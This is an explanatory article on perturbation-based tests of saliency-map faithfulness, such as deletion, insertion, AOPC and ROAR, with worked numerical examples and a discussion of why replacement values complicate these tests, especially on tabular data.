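# Perturbation tests of whether saliency maps are faithful to the model, and why they are hard to apply to tabular data

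## What a saliency map claims, and what it means to test it

A saliency map is a heat map laid over an image to show which parts a neural network used to classify it. Engineers use these maps to find out why a network fails, and a doctor might use one to see which region of a scan led to a diagnosis. A map can be wrong about the network, and looking at the map won't reveal the error. Researchers therefore test maps by perturbation, which means altering the pixels that a map marks as important, or scrambling the network itself, and recording what changes. These tests were developed for images, and they are harder to apply to the tabular data that many models in banks, hospitals and insurance companies use.

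### From class scores to heat maps

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns a number, called the class score, for each category it covers. The category with the highest score becomes the label. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, so it returned 1,000 scores per photograph. They wanted to rank the pixels of one photograph by their influence on one of those scores.

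Their ranking is an example of feature attribution. A feature is one entry of a model's input, such as a pixel in an image or a column in a table. A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, giving how much each contributed to one prediction. When the features are pixels, colouring each pixel by its number produces a heat map called a saliency map.

The word "contributed" is imprecise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that an attribution over *d* features has *d* unknowns, but a single prediction supplies only one equation. Infinitely many attributions satisfy that equation, so every method needs its own assumptions to pick one. The five methods below, which recur throughout the literature on testing, make different assumptions.

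The simplest is the plain gradient. If the class score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the weights would show which pixels counted most. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but close to any particular image a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights are then the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues take the size of the derivative, using the largest of the three colour channels *k* at each pixel:

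$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|$$

Here $S_c$ is the score for class *c* and $I_{ijk}$ is the value of channel *k* at row *i* and column *j*. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map.

A gradient is a slope, though, and the top of a hill can be flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input, whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays level after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the only feature in the model gets no credit for the output. Their own method, integrated gradients, avoids this by comparing the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input, then multiplies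 by the distance each feature has moved:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so the feature correctly receives a credit of 1. The attributions always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. A drawback of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is that a feature whose value equals its baseline value gets zero credit however the network uses it, as black pixels do when the baseline is black.

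Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, look inside the network. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids $A^k$, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the *Z* cells of each grid to get a weight for that grid, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative values to zero (the ReLU function):

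$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The map is coarse, 14 cells by 14 for the networks they used, and it shows only evidence in favour of the class.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), needs no access to the network's internals. It cuts the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of patches, and records the network's score for each altered image. It then fits a small linear model to these scores, giving the most weight to the images closest to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the attribution. The linear model is a surrogate, a simple stand-in for a complicated model, and it needs to approximate the network only near the original image.

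SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) comes from game theory. Shapley proposed in 1953 a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko brought the idea to machine learning in 2010, according to the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the prediction as the winnings. Reveal the features one at a time and credit each with the change in expected output when it appears. The credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders:

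$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

*N* is the set of all *M* features, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are known. Most models cannot take an input with missing values, so practical versions of SHAP replace them with values from the data, often treating the features as if they were independent. LIME and SHAP therefore already "remove" features, and perturbation tests depend on the same operation.

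These methods can disagree even about a function simple enough to check by hand. Sundararajan and colleagues take $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is always the smaller of the two along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives each feature one half, because the output rises only when the second feature is switched to its input value, and either feature can be second. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective". The disagreement is also large on real models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below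 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### Plausible maps and faithful maps

The natural way to judge a saliency map is to look at whether it makes sense. An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows both the appeal and the trouble of this approach. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something the model might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

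A saliency map can be faithful to the model without looking plausible to a person, and plausible without being faithful. The map that highlights the snow and ignores the dog looks strange, but it describes this classifier correctly, so the students drew the right conclusion from it. Had LIME malfunctioned and highlighted the snow by accident, they would have drawn the same conclusion about a model that might have been sound. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that people cannot confidently tell whether an unexpected explanation comes from a flawed model or a flawed explanation method. The reverse error is probably more dangerous, because a map that neatly outlines the dog looks reassuring even if the network is relying on the snow.

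The researchers in the husky experiment knew the answer because they had planted it, but nobody has such an answer for an ordinary trained network. Its weights can all be inspected, but there are millions of them, and nobody can tell from them how much a given pixel mattered. As $\min(x_1, x_2)$ shows, even complete knowledge of a function may not fully settle how to divide credit among its inputs. Researchers have therefore devised many indirect tests. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use measures of explanation quality, and sorted the measures into 41 groups.

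### External and internal fidelity

"Matching the model" can mean two things. *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) draws the distinction and credits it to *Model-Agnostic Interpretability with Shapley Values* (Messalas, Kanellopoulos and Makris, 2019). External fidelity is how often the output implied by an explanation agrees with the model's output, regardless of how the model reached it. Internal fidelity, which most papers call "faithfulness", is how well the explanation matches the process by which the model reached its output.

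Suppose a bank's model refuses loans because of low income, and a surrogate of that model refuses them because of postcode. If richer and poorer applicants live in different places, the two will agree on nearly every case. The surrogate then has high external fidelity, although it is wrong about the reason for every refusal. According to the online catalogue of evaluation measures kept by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, surrogates can perform about as well as the original model without sharing its reasoning. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) makes the same point about surrogates of computer simulations, where equally accurate ones can rest on completely different attributions. For a saliency map, we want to know the internal fidelity, and external fidelity often can't be measured anyway, because a heat map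 by itself implies no output to compare with the network's.

Velmurugan and colleagues list three routes to testing it. One is to explain a transparent model, meaning a model simple enough that the features it used can be read off directly, and to compare the explanation with what the model actually did. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME in this way on two sets of 2,000 product reviews. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review, so that the truly important words were known, and measured recall:

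$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{number of truly used features that the explanation names}}{\text{number of truly used features}}$$

LIME's recall was above 90% for both kinds of model on both sets. This is a strong result, but recall does not penalize LIME for naming words that the model ignored. Velmurugan and colleagues also stress that success on a simple model does not imply success on a complicated one, which is where people need explanations.

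Another approach applies one explanation method to both a surrogate and the original model and measures how closely the two explanations agree. Messalas and colleagues do this with Shapley values and a measure they call Top *j* Similarity. This is a sensible test of the surrogate, but it cannot show that the explanation method is accurate, because a method that is wrong about both models in the same way will produce two explanations that agree.

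The last route is perturbation. The tester removes or alters the features that an attribution ranks highest and measures how far the model's output moves; deletion and insertion tests do this step by step, taking features away or putting them back in order of claimed importance. If the attribution is faithful, the output should move a good deal. The attraction is obvious: the test needs no answer key, and it runs on the very model whose explanations are in doubt. Velmurugan and colleagues think it the most promising of the three. (A related family of tests scrambles the model instead of the input, and checks that the map changes.)

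Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected to perturbation tests in 2017. Altering an image's most important pixels may make it unlike anything in the training data, and the network's score may fall for that reason alone. The researchers wrote that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate artefacts of altering the data from faults of the model and faults of the attribution method. They instead relied on axioms, which are properties any good method should have, such as assigning zero to a feature the model ignores. Tests are still needed because, as Wang and colleagues note, a method can satisfy the axioms and still fail to produce a meaningful explanation.

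### From pixels to columns

In tabular data, each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan applicant, and each column is a feature. The features often include both numbers, like age, and categories, like occupation. A common model for such data is the decision tree, a branching series of questions about one column at a time. Velmurugan and colleagues illustrate it with a tree that predicts diabetes. For a patient with a glucose level under 127.5 and more than five pregnancies, the tree predicts "positive". The tree used only those two features to make this prediction.

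A single small tree is easy to follow but usually not very accurate, so practitioners combine many. A random forest trains hundreds of trees on random samples of the data and averages their predictions. A boosted ensemble adds trees in sequence, fitting each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones. Boosted ensembles still compete with deep networks on tabular data. Nobody can follow hundreds of trees at once, so attributions are needed again, but fewer methods are suitable. A tree's output is constant between thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient methods are uninformative. Grad-CAM requires convolutional layers, which trees don't have. LIME and SHAP require only the model's outputs, and Velmurugan and colleagues set out to evaluate these two methods.

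In a perturbation test, the tester can blur a patch of an image, paint it grey, or delete a word from a text. The diabetes tree requires a number for glucose, so the tester "removes" glucose by writing in a different number, called the replacement value. If the tester writes in 110, the patient stays on the same branch and the prediction doesn't change, even though the tree used glucose. If the tester writes in 140, the patient goes down another branch and the prediction may well change. The test result can therefore depend on the replacement value even when the attribution and the model stay the same. This raises the question of whether perturbation tests, which were built for images and text, can still distinguish faithful attributions from unfaithful ones on tabular data.

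## Deletion and insertion tests on images, step by step

A deletion test needs a trained network, an image, and a saliency map of that image. The tester ranks the pixels, or small patches of pixels, by their importance in the map. The tester then replaces the top-ranked one with something uninformative, such as black, runs the network on the altered image, and records the score for the original class. The tester repeats this with the next one in the ranking until the whole image has been replaced. The scores are plotted against the fraction of the image replaced, which usually gives a falling curve, and the test result is the area under it. A small area is evidence that the map is faithful, because it means the score fell early.

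### A worked example with four patches

Suppose an image has just four patches and the network gives the correct class a score of 1.0. Replacing patch A costs 0.5 of that score, B costs 0.3, C costs 0.1 and D costs nothing, and the costs simply add up. A map that ranks the patches correctly produces the scores 1.0, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Each step replaces a quarter of the image, so the area consists of four strips, each 0.25 wide and as high as the average of its two ends:

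$$0.25 \times (0.75 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.3375$$

A map that ranks the patches exactly backwards produces 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, for an area of 0.7625. The areas for all other orders fall in between. Averaging the curves for all 24 possible orders gives a straight line from 1.0 down to 0.1, with an area of 0.55, which is what a map with no information about the network would get on average.

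When the costs add up like this and the score starts at 1, there is a formula for the area. Let $d$ be the number of patches and $c_p$ the cost of the patch that the map puts in place $p$:

$$\text{area} = 1 - \sum_{p=1}^{d} c_p \, \frac{d - p + \tfrac{1}{2}}{d}$$

With four patches, the fractions are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. A given change in the model's score therefore counts seven times as much for the first patch as for the last, so the test mostly checks the top of the ranking.

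### From flipped pixels to blocks of noise

The test grew out of an experiment on handwritten digits in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015). The paper introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that passes the class score backwards through the network, dividing it among the neurons of each layer until it reaches the pixels. The researchers decided against checking the resulting maps by how well the highlighted pixels matched the digit's shape, because blank pixels can be evidence too. The open top of a 4, for example, distinguishes it from a 9.

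Bach and colleagues flipped pixels by multiplying their values by −1, on a scale from −1 (white) to 1 (black). They did this to about a thousand 3s and a thousand 4s, using a network that classified 99.2% of digits correctly. When they flipped the highest-ranked pixels first, the score for the correct digit fell quickly, and the 3s turned into 8s. The score fell much more slowly when they started with pixels whose scores on the map were near zero. They also flipped pixels at random for comparison. They admitted that digits gave their method a mild advantage, since a network can learn digits well and probably learns them much as people do. They also noted that flipping would not apply directly to photographs, whose pixels are rarely just black or white.

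Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the procedure to photographs. They treat a map as an ordered list of locations $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_L$ and remove information at each in turn:

$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g\big(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\big)$$

The function $g$ fills a block of 9 by 9 pixels around the location with random values. The quality of the map is the average fall in the class score $f$, which they call the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

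$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \Big\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for an average over all the images. A larger value of this measure is better, unlike the area under the curve, where smaller is better. In the four-patch example, the correct order gives (0 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.9)/5 = 0.62, and the reverse order gives 0.28.

Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 blocks, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared only about the order of the important regions. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections and repeated the test ten times to even out the effect of the random values. LRP came first on all three collections, ahead of the plain gradient and an older method called deconvolution. All five researchers had also worked on LRP, but they argue that the test doesn't favour it, since the test doesn't depend on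 how LRP divides up the score. This seems right, although the result would be more reassuring if others had run the comparison.

Their most useful addition was a control in which they repeated the test on every image, removing the blocks in random order. On SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, the gradient maps did worse than the random order. Removing blocks from a photograph usually lowers the score whatever the order, so without the control the gradient maps could have seemed modestly successful. Samek and colleagues suspect that the gradient maps failed because the network had been trained on a different collection, and its gradients were uninformative on these unfamiliar images.

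### Searching for the most damaging deletion

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, turned the test into a way of making maps. Instead of asking how much damage a given map's deletions do, they search for the smallest deletion that does great damage, and use that deletion as the map. A mask $m$ gives each pixel a number from 1 (keep) to 0 (delete), $\Phi(x; m)$ is the image after the deletion, and $f_c$ is the score for class $c$:

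$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c\big(\Phi(x; m)\big)$$

The first term penalises deleting much of the image, the second penalises a high score after deletion, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. This is called the deletion game. In the matching preservation game, the goal is to find the smallest part of the image that keeps the score high.

Anyone can check such a map by deleting the region it highlights. For a photograph of a truck, another method had highlighted the back bumper. Fong and Vedaldi blurred the bumper, and the network's probability for "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850. For a picture of chocolate sauce, their own mask covered the spoon instead of the jar, and blurring the spoon lowered the chocolate sauce score more than blurring the jar did. The network's training pictures of chocolate sauce seem to contain more spoons than jars.

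To compare methods over many images, they drew a box around the brightest part of each map, blurred everything inside it, and looked for the smallest box that cut the score by 80, 90, 95 or 99%. The boxes were smallest, on average, for their masks. These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, so *REVEX* (2024), a comparison of explanation methods for video, prefers areas under curves, which sum up the results at every threshold.

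### RISE and the insertion test

Most researchers now use the version of the deletion test from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which tracks the class probability as pixels are removed and reports the area under the curve. *RISE* pairs this with an insertion test, which starts from an image stripped of information and restores the pixels in order of claimed importance. If the map is faithful, the probability should rise early, so a large area is good.

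In the four-patch example, insertion starts with all four patches replaced. Restoring A, B, C and D in that order gives scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and an area of 0.7625. Deletion gave the same area for the backwards order, because restoring the most important patches first produces the same images as deleting the least important first, in reverse. DFKI's catalogue of evaluation measures calls the two deletion orders "most relevant first" and "least relevant first". Deleting the most relevant features first tests whether the features a map ranks highly matter. Deleting the least relevant first, or equivalently inserting the most relevant first, tests whether the map has left important features near the bottom.

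A map can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose an image has four patches, one for each of a dog's ears and two of background, and the network's score for "dog" is 1.0 if at least one ear is visible and 0.1 if neither is. A map ranks the left ear first and the right ear last. Under insertion, the score rises to 1.0 at the first step and stays there, so the area under the curve is 0.8875, the best possible. Under deletion, the score stays at 1.0 until the last step, so the area is also 0.8875, which is the worst possible. The map does well on insertion because it ranks enough of the evidence first, but to do well on deletion it would have to rank all of the evidence first.

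Some researchers therefore combine the two, for instance by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. If both tests use the same replacement value, a random order scores zero on average, which gives the combined number a natural reference point. Petsiuk and colleagues used different ones, a constant colour for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion, and the reference point is then lost. (They chose blur because a patch restored to a blank canvas can create false evidence: an oval patch may look like a balloon.)

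Petsiuk and colleagues' explanation method, also called RISE, multiplies the image by thousands of random masks that darken parts of it. It records the network's probability for the class each time, then averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the probability high. Pixels that were usually visible when the probability was high are therefore bright on the map. Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with three other methods, using two networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, on photographs from ImageNet, the source of the 1,000 categories mentioned earlier. The sliding-window method in the table covers one square of the image at a time and records the fall in the score.

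| Method | ResNet50, deletion (low is good) | ResNet50, insertion (high is good) | VGG16, deletion | VGG16, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE leads in every column, but the margins vary. On VGG16, RISE's deletion area is only 0.0034 smaller than LIME's, and its standard deviation over three runs is 0.0025. The table has no row for a random order, so a reader cannot tell how much better each method does than a random ranking.

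Only the insertion scores are better for ResNet50; all four methods have better (lower) deletion scores on VGG16. Petsiuk and colleagues nevertheless remark that the values are better for ResNet50, which they find intuitive because it is the better classifier. A network that is less confident about the original photographs starts its deletion curve lower and ends its insertion curve lower, which shrinks the area under both. Lower confidence in VGG16 could therefore produce these scores even if the maps for both networks were equally good.

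### Only the ranking counts

A saliency map gives every pixel a number, but the test uses the numbers only to rank the pixels. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes this explicit in its formal definition of the AOPC, where the map's only role is to supply the ranking that determines which sets of pixels the tester removes. In the four-patch example, a map with the values 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 gets an area of 0.3375. A map with the values 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 gets the same area, although it assigns nearly all the importance to patch A. A person would draw quite different conclusions about the network from the two heat maps.

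Some newer measures do use the sizes of the attributions. In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) report the deletion and insertion areas alongside Magnitude Aligned Scoring, which assesses whether the network's confidence changes in step with the amount of attribution inserted or deleted. The choice of measure can change which method scores better. On Inception-v3, BlurIG, a variant of integrated gradients, has a better insertion area than their own method (0.758 against 0.709), but their method scores higher on the magnitude-aligned version of insertion (0.761 against 0.735).

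Adding up sizes can also fail, because patches do not always act separately. Suppose two patches have no effect alone but together raise the score from 0 to 1, and a map credits them with $a$ and $b$. Inserting only the first patch leaves an error of $|a|$, inserting only the second leaves $|b|$, and inserting both leaves $|1 - a - b|$. These three errors always sum to at least 1, so no choice of $a$ and $b$ predicts every insertion. In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2025) prove a similar general result for networks that compute their output as a sum of single-feature contributions. In the cases they calculated, the smallest achievable total error grew exponentially with the number of features. Assigning credit to suitable groups of features can reduce the error to zero.

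A ranking of patches that is best at one size may also not be best at another. Suppose patch A alone gives a score of 0.4, and B or C alone gives 0.3. B and C together give 0.9, but A with either of them gives only 0.6. The best single patch is A and the best pair is B and C, so no ranking is best at both sizes. A mediocre area under the curve may therefore reflect a network that no single ranking can describe.

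### What earns a good score

A map's score depends on the network as well as on the map. In a second network, deleting any of the four patches lowers the output by 0.225, for the same total drop of 0.9. Every deletion order then gives an area of 0.55, so even a perfect map does no better than chance. For the original network, a map that wrongly swaps A and B still gets a better area, 0.3875. The best scores go to maps of networks that depend on few features, so comparing maps makes sense only if they describe the same network on the same images.

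The kind of photograph has a similar effect. Samek and colleagues found higher AOPC values on ImageNet photographs than on two collections of scenes, and the explanation methods also beat the random order by a larger margin on ImageNet. They attribute this to the background, which matters less in a photograph of an object than in a cluttered scene, where evidence is almost everywhere. They also followed one network through its training and found that the AOPC of its maps rose along with its accuracy. They took this as a sign that AOPC could help to judge networks, but it is also a reason not to use AOPC to compare explanation methods across networks.

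For a given network, maps that concentrate on a few sensitive pixels score better on deletion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports both scores for an attribution method that divides the image into a grid, using several grid sizes. As the grid became finer and the maps sharper, the deletion area improved from 0.097 to 0.090, but the insertion area worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. A more spread-out map does better on insertion because it restores secondary evidence early. The paper prefers deletion to insertion because the early steps of deletion stay close to the original image, while insertion starts from a canvas that looks nothing like it.

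Changing a pixel can lower a network's score even if that pixel was not evidence for the original prediction, because networks can respond wildly to small, odd patterns that never occur in ordinary photographs. The first masks that Fong and Vedaldi's search produced relied on such patterns. For a picture of a cup, the mask had structured swirls along the rim. For a picture containing a pole, it put sharp artefacts in the sky and did not cover the pole. Both masks lowered the score, but neither explained how the network had recognised the original picture. Fong and Vedaldi got more sensible masks by forcing them to be smooth and shifting them slightly at random during the search, so that a mask could not depend on one exact pattern. A deletion test has no such safeguard, so if a map happens to rank first the pixels whose replacement confuses the network, the area under its curve will be small.

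A method can also benefit from resembling the test. RISE makes its maps by darkening parts of the image and recording the class probability, which is also what the deletion test does. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that such a resemblance may have helped BlurIG, which leads on both areas in their comparison. BlurIG builds its maps by blurring the image step by step, and their tests also replace pixels with blur. *REVEX* presents using the same blur for explanations and tests as an advantage because it keeps the two consistent, but this favours methods that use that kind of blur.

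### Use on current models

The tests remain standard in 2026. Martino and Tschiatschek ran them on six image networks to compare their method with ten others. They also used the two areas and a third measure to choose their method's settings.

Researchers have also applied the tests to vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. These models have no single class score to record, so *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) records the probability the model assigns to its original answer as the image changes. The paper rescales this so that a blank image scores 0 and the intact image scores 100, and reports the score after deleting or restoring 5, 15 and 30% of the pixels.

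They tested seven kinds of map on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, with 1,000 images from each of three collections. On photographs with captions, deleting the top 5% of pixels from their own maps lowered the value to 71, compared with 76 for the best rival and 86 for Grad-CAM. Insertion worked less well when only a small fraction of pixels was restored. On a second collection, restoring the top 5% gave a negative value for all seven kinds of map, which means that the original answer was less probable than with no image at all. Seeing a few fragments on a blank canvas apparently misleads the model more than it helps. The published comparison again does not include a random order.

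### Explainers trained on the test itself

If a small deletion area and a large insertion area are the marks of a good map, one can train a network to produce maps that have them. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, did this in October 2026. Their explainer, Ra-NEM, is a second network attached to the one it explains, whose weights stay fixed. For each training image, the explainer ranks all the pixels. The training procedure picks a number $k$ at random, keeps the $k$ highest-ranked pixels, replaces the others, and rewards the explainer if the class probability stays high. The loss for an attribution $a$ of an image $x$ is

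$$\mathcal{L}(a \mid x) = -\sum_{k \in J} \delta\big(x, \omega(x, \text{top}_k(a))\big)$$

Here $J$ is the random set of sizes, $\omega$ replaces every pixel outside the top $k$, and $\delta$ is the probability of the original class. The insertion area is the average of this probability over all sizes, so lowering the loss raises the area. Picking the top $k$ pixels is all-or-nothing and has no useful gradient, so Møller and colleagues add random noise to the ranking and use a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient.

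Møller and colleagues trained the explainer on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others, scoring each method by its insertion area minus its deletion area. Averaged over four networks, Ra-NEM scored 0.494 and RISE 0.422. Ra-NEM takes about 0.004 seconds per map and RISE nearly 13, because Ra-NEM predicts the map in one pass instead of trying thousands of masks. It came first on three of the networks but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.395 and RISE 0.532. Møller and colleagues suggest that Ra-NEM sometimes highlights the wrong area because it predicts a map without checking it against the network's output for that image.

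A high score from such an explainer shows that, on photographs it had not seen, the pixels it ranked highly kept the class probability up when restored and brought it down when removed. The score measures how the network responds to altered images. It is weaker evidence that the network relied on those pixels in the original photograph, since training would reward any ranking that moves the output, including one that exploits odd reactions like those to the swirls on the cup. Training on many images probably makes it harder to exploit the quirks of a single picture, but exploiting quirks that recur across pictures would still raise the score.

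Møller and colleagues also ran tests that didn't rely on the two areas. Adding slight noise to the image changed Ra-NEM's maps little, while scrambling the network's weights changed them a great deal. Ra-NEM also needed to black out the smallest share of the image to change the prediction, 17% on ResNet50 against 24% for RISE. This last result adds little, because blacking out pixels was part of the training. Once an explainer has been trained on a test, evidence of internal fidelity has to come from elsewhere, such as tests on a network whose important features are already known.

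## What replaces the removed pixels, and what retraining changes

A convolutional network takes a complete grid of numbers as input, so a tester can "remove" a pixel only by replacing its value. The tester wants the replacement to carry no information, but the network processes it like any other part of the picture. The score may therefore fall because of the replacement value as well as the loss of the original one.

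### Black, mean colour, noise, blur and inpainting

A black square adds four sharp edges to a photograph, and image networks respond to edges. Black is still a popular replacement for removed pixels because a pixel value near zero seems neutral. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random 16 by 16 pixel patches of ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated categories, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which the blacked-out photographs somewhat resemble. Once a quarter of the image was black, most predictions had little to do with the original picture.

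A flat mean colour contrasts less with its surroundings than black does, but it still has edges. Jain and colleagues tried the average colour of the whole collection and got much the same results as with black. Some testers instead fill each segment of the image with that segment's own mean colour, which hides too little. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight ways of colouring segments, and this one hid the least from the network, especially when the segments were smaller. A small segment usually has nearly uniform colour, so filling it with its mean barely changes it.

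Random noise thoroughly destroys the original content, but it adds a grainy texture that ordinary photographs don't have. When Jain and colleagues gave every removed pixel its own random colour, the ResNet-50 made much the same kinds of errors as when the removed pixels were black.

Blur creates no hard edges inside the region, and it disturbed the network less than the flat colours did, but it still had some effect. It may also leave enough to recognise. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell the category of photographs they had blurred completely. Blur keeps large shapes and colours, so if a network recognises an orange by its colour, blurring the orange may barely lower the score. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the orange did not matter.

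Inpainting fills the gap with plausible content predicted from the rest of the image. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, give the reasoning behind it. The question is what the classifier would output if it had not seen region $r$, and the answer is an average over everything that could have been there:

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[f_c(x_{\setminus r}, \hat{x}_r)\big]$$

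Here $x_{\setminus r}$ is the rest of the image, $\hat{x}_r$ is a possible filling drawn from a generative model, and $f_c$ is the classifier's probability for class *c*. Chang and colleagues used such fillings to make saliency maps. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, added an inpainter to three attribution methods, and all three improved on several measures, including the deletion test. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses inpainting in the test itself. With inpainting, the attribution methods beat a random selection of pixels by a wider margin than with simpler replacements.

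A good inpainter can also restore the evidence that the tester removed. If the tester removes one of a dog's ears, the inpainter will probably paint a new one, and the score will stay high even if the network relied on the ear. The result therefore also depends on what the inpainter has learned about dogs. Inpainting also doesn't rule out odd reactions to small patterns. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review that used a simple inpainting algorithm in its deletion tests, reports that the score fell by far the most steeply at first with integrated gradients, but then stalled. The review links this to adversarial examples, which are small changes to an image that make a network fail.

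Choosing a replacement value resembles choosing a baseline for integrated gradients. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) connects the choice of baseline to the same question of what it means for a feature to be missing. The two choices are still separate, so a tester can use blur to test a map that was made with a black baseline.

### Lost evidence or a strange image

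Deleting pixels can lower the network's score because it removes evidence the network was using or, as Sundararajan and colleagues objected, because it makes the image unlike anything in the training data (off-distribution). The deletion curve does not separate these two effects.

This can badly distort the result. In the four-patch example from the previous section, suppose that a single black patch, wherever it is, disrupts the network so much that the score drops to 0.1 and stays there. Every removal order then produces the scores 1.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, for an area of 0.2125. All maps now get the same area, which is better than the perfect map's earlier 0.3375, so the test can't be used to rank them.

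Jain and colleagues tested how a ResNet-50's predictions changed when they blacked out the top-ranked image patches. They used four rankings: one from a LIME map of that network, one from a LIME map of the same design trained from a different random start, one from a LIME map of a different type of network, and one random. All four changed the predictions at roughly the same rate. LIME also works by covering patches, so the replacement value affects the maps as well. When they made LIME maps of the ResNet-50 with eight different replacement colours, the top patches for different colours agreed little more than random selections would.

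A random-order control exposes this failure, because no map will beat it by much. But subtracting the random result doesn't fully correct for it, because the network may react quite differently to losing the scattered pixels one map picks than to losing the single large region another picks.

### ROAR: remove the pixels, then train again

If the trouble is that the network has never seen images with pixels missing, one can train a network on such images. This is the idea of a retraining test. The best-known version is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. It works as follows:

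1. Train a network on the original images.
2. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every image, in both the training set and the test set.
3. In each image, replace the top 10% of pixels with the mean colour.
4. Train a new network of the same design, from random starting weights, on the altered training images.
5. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels.

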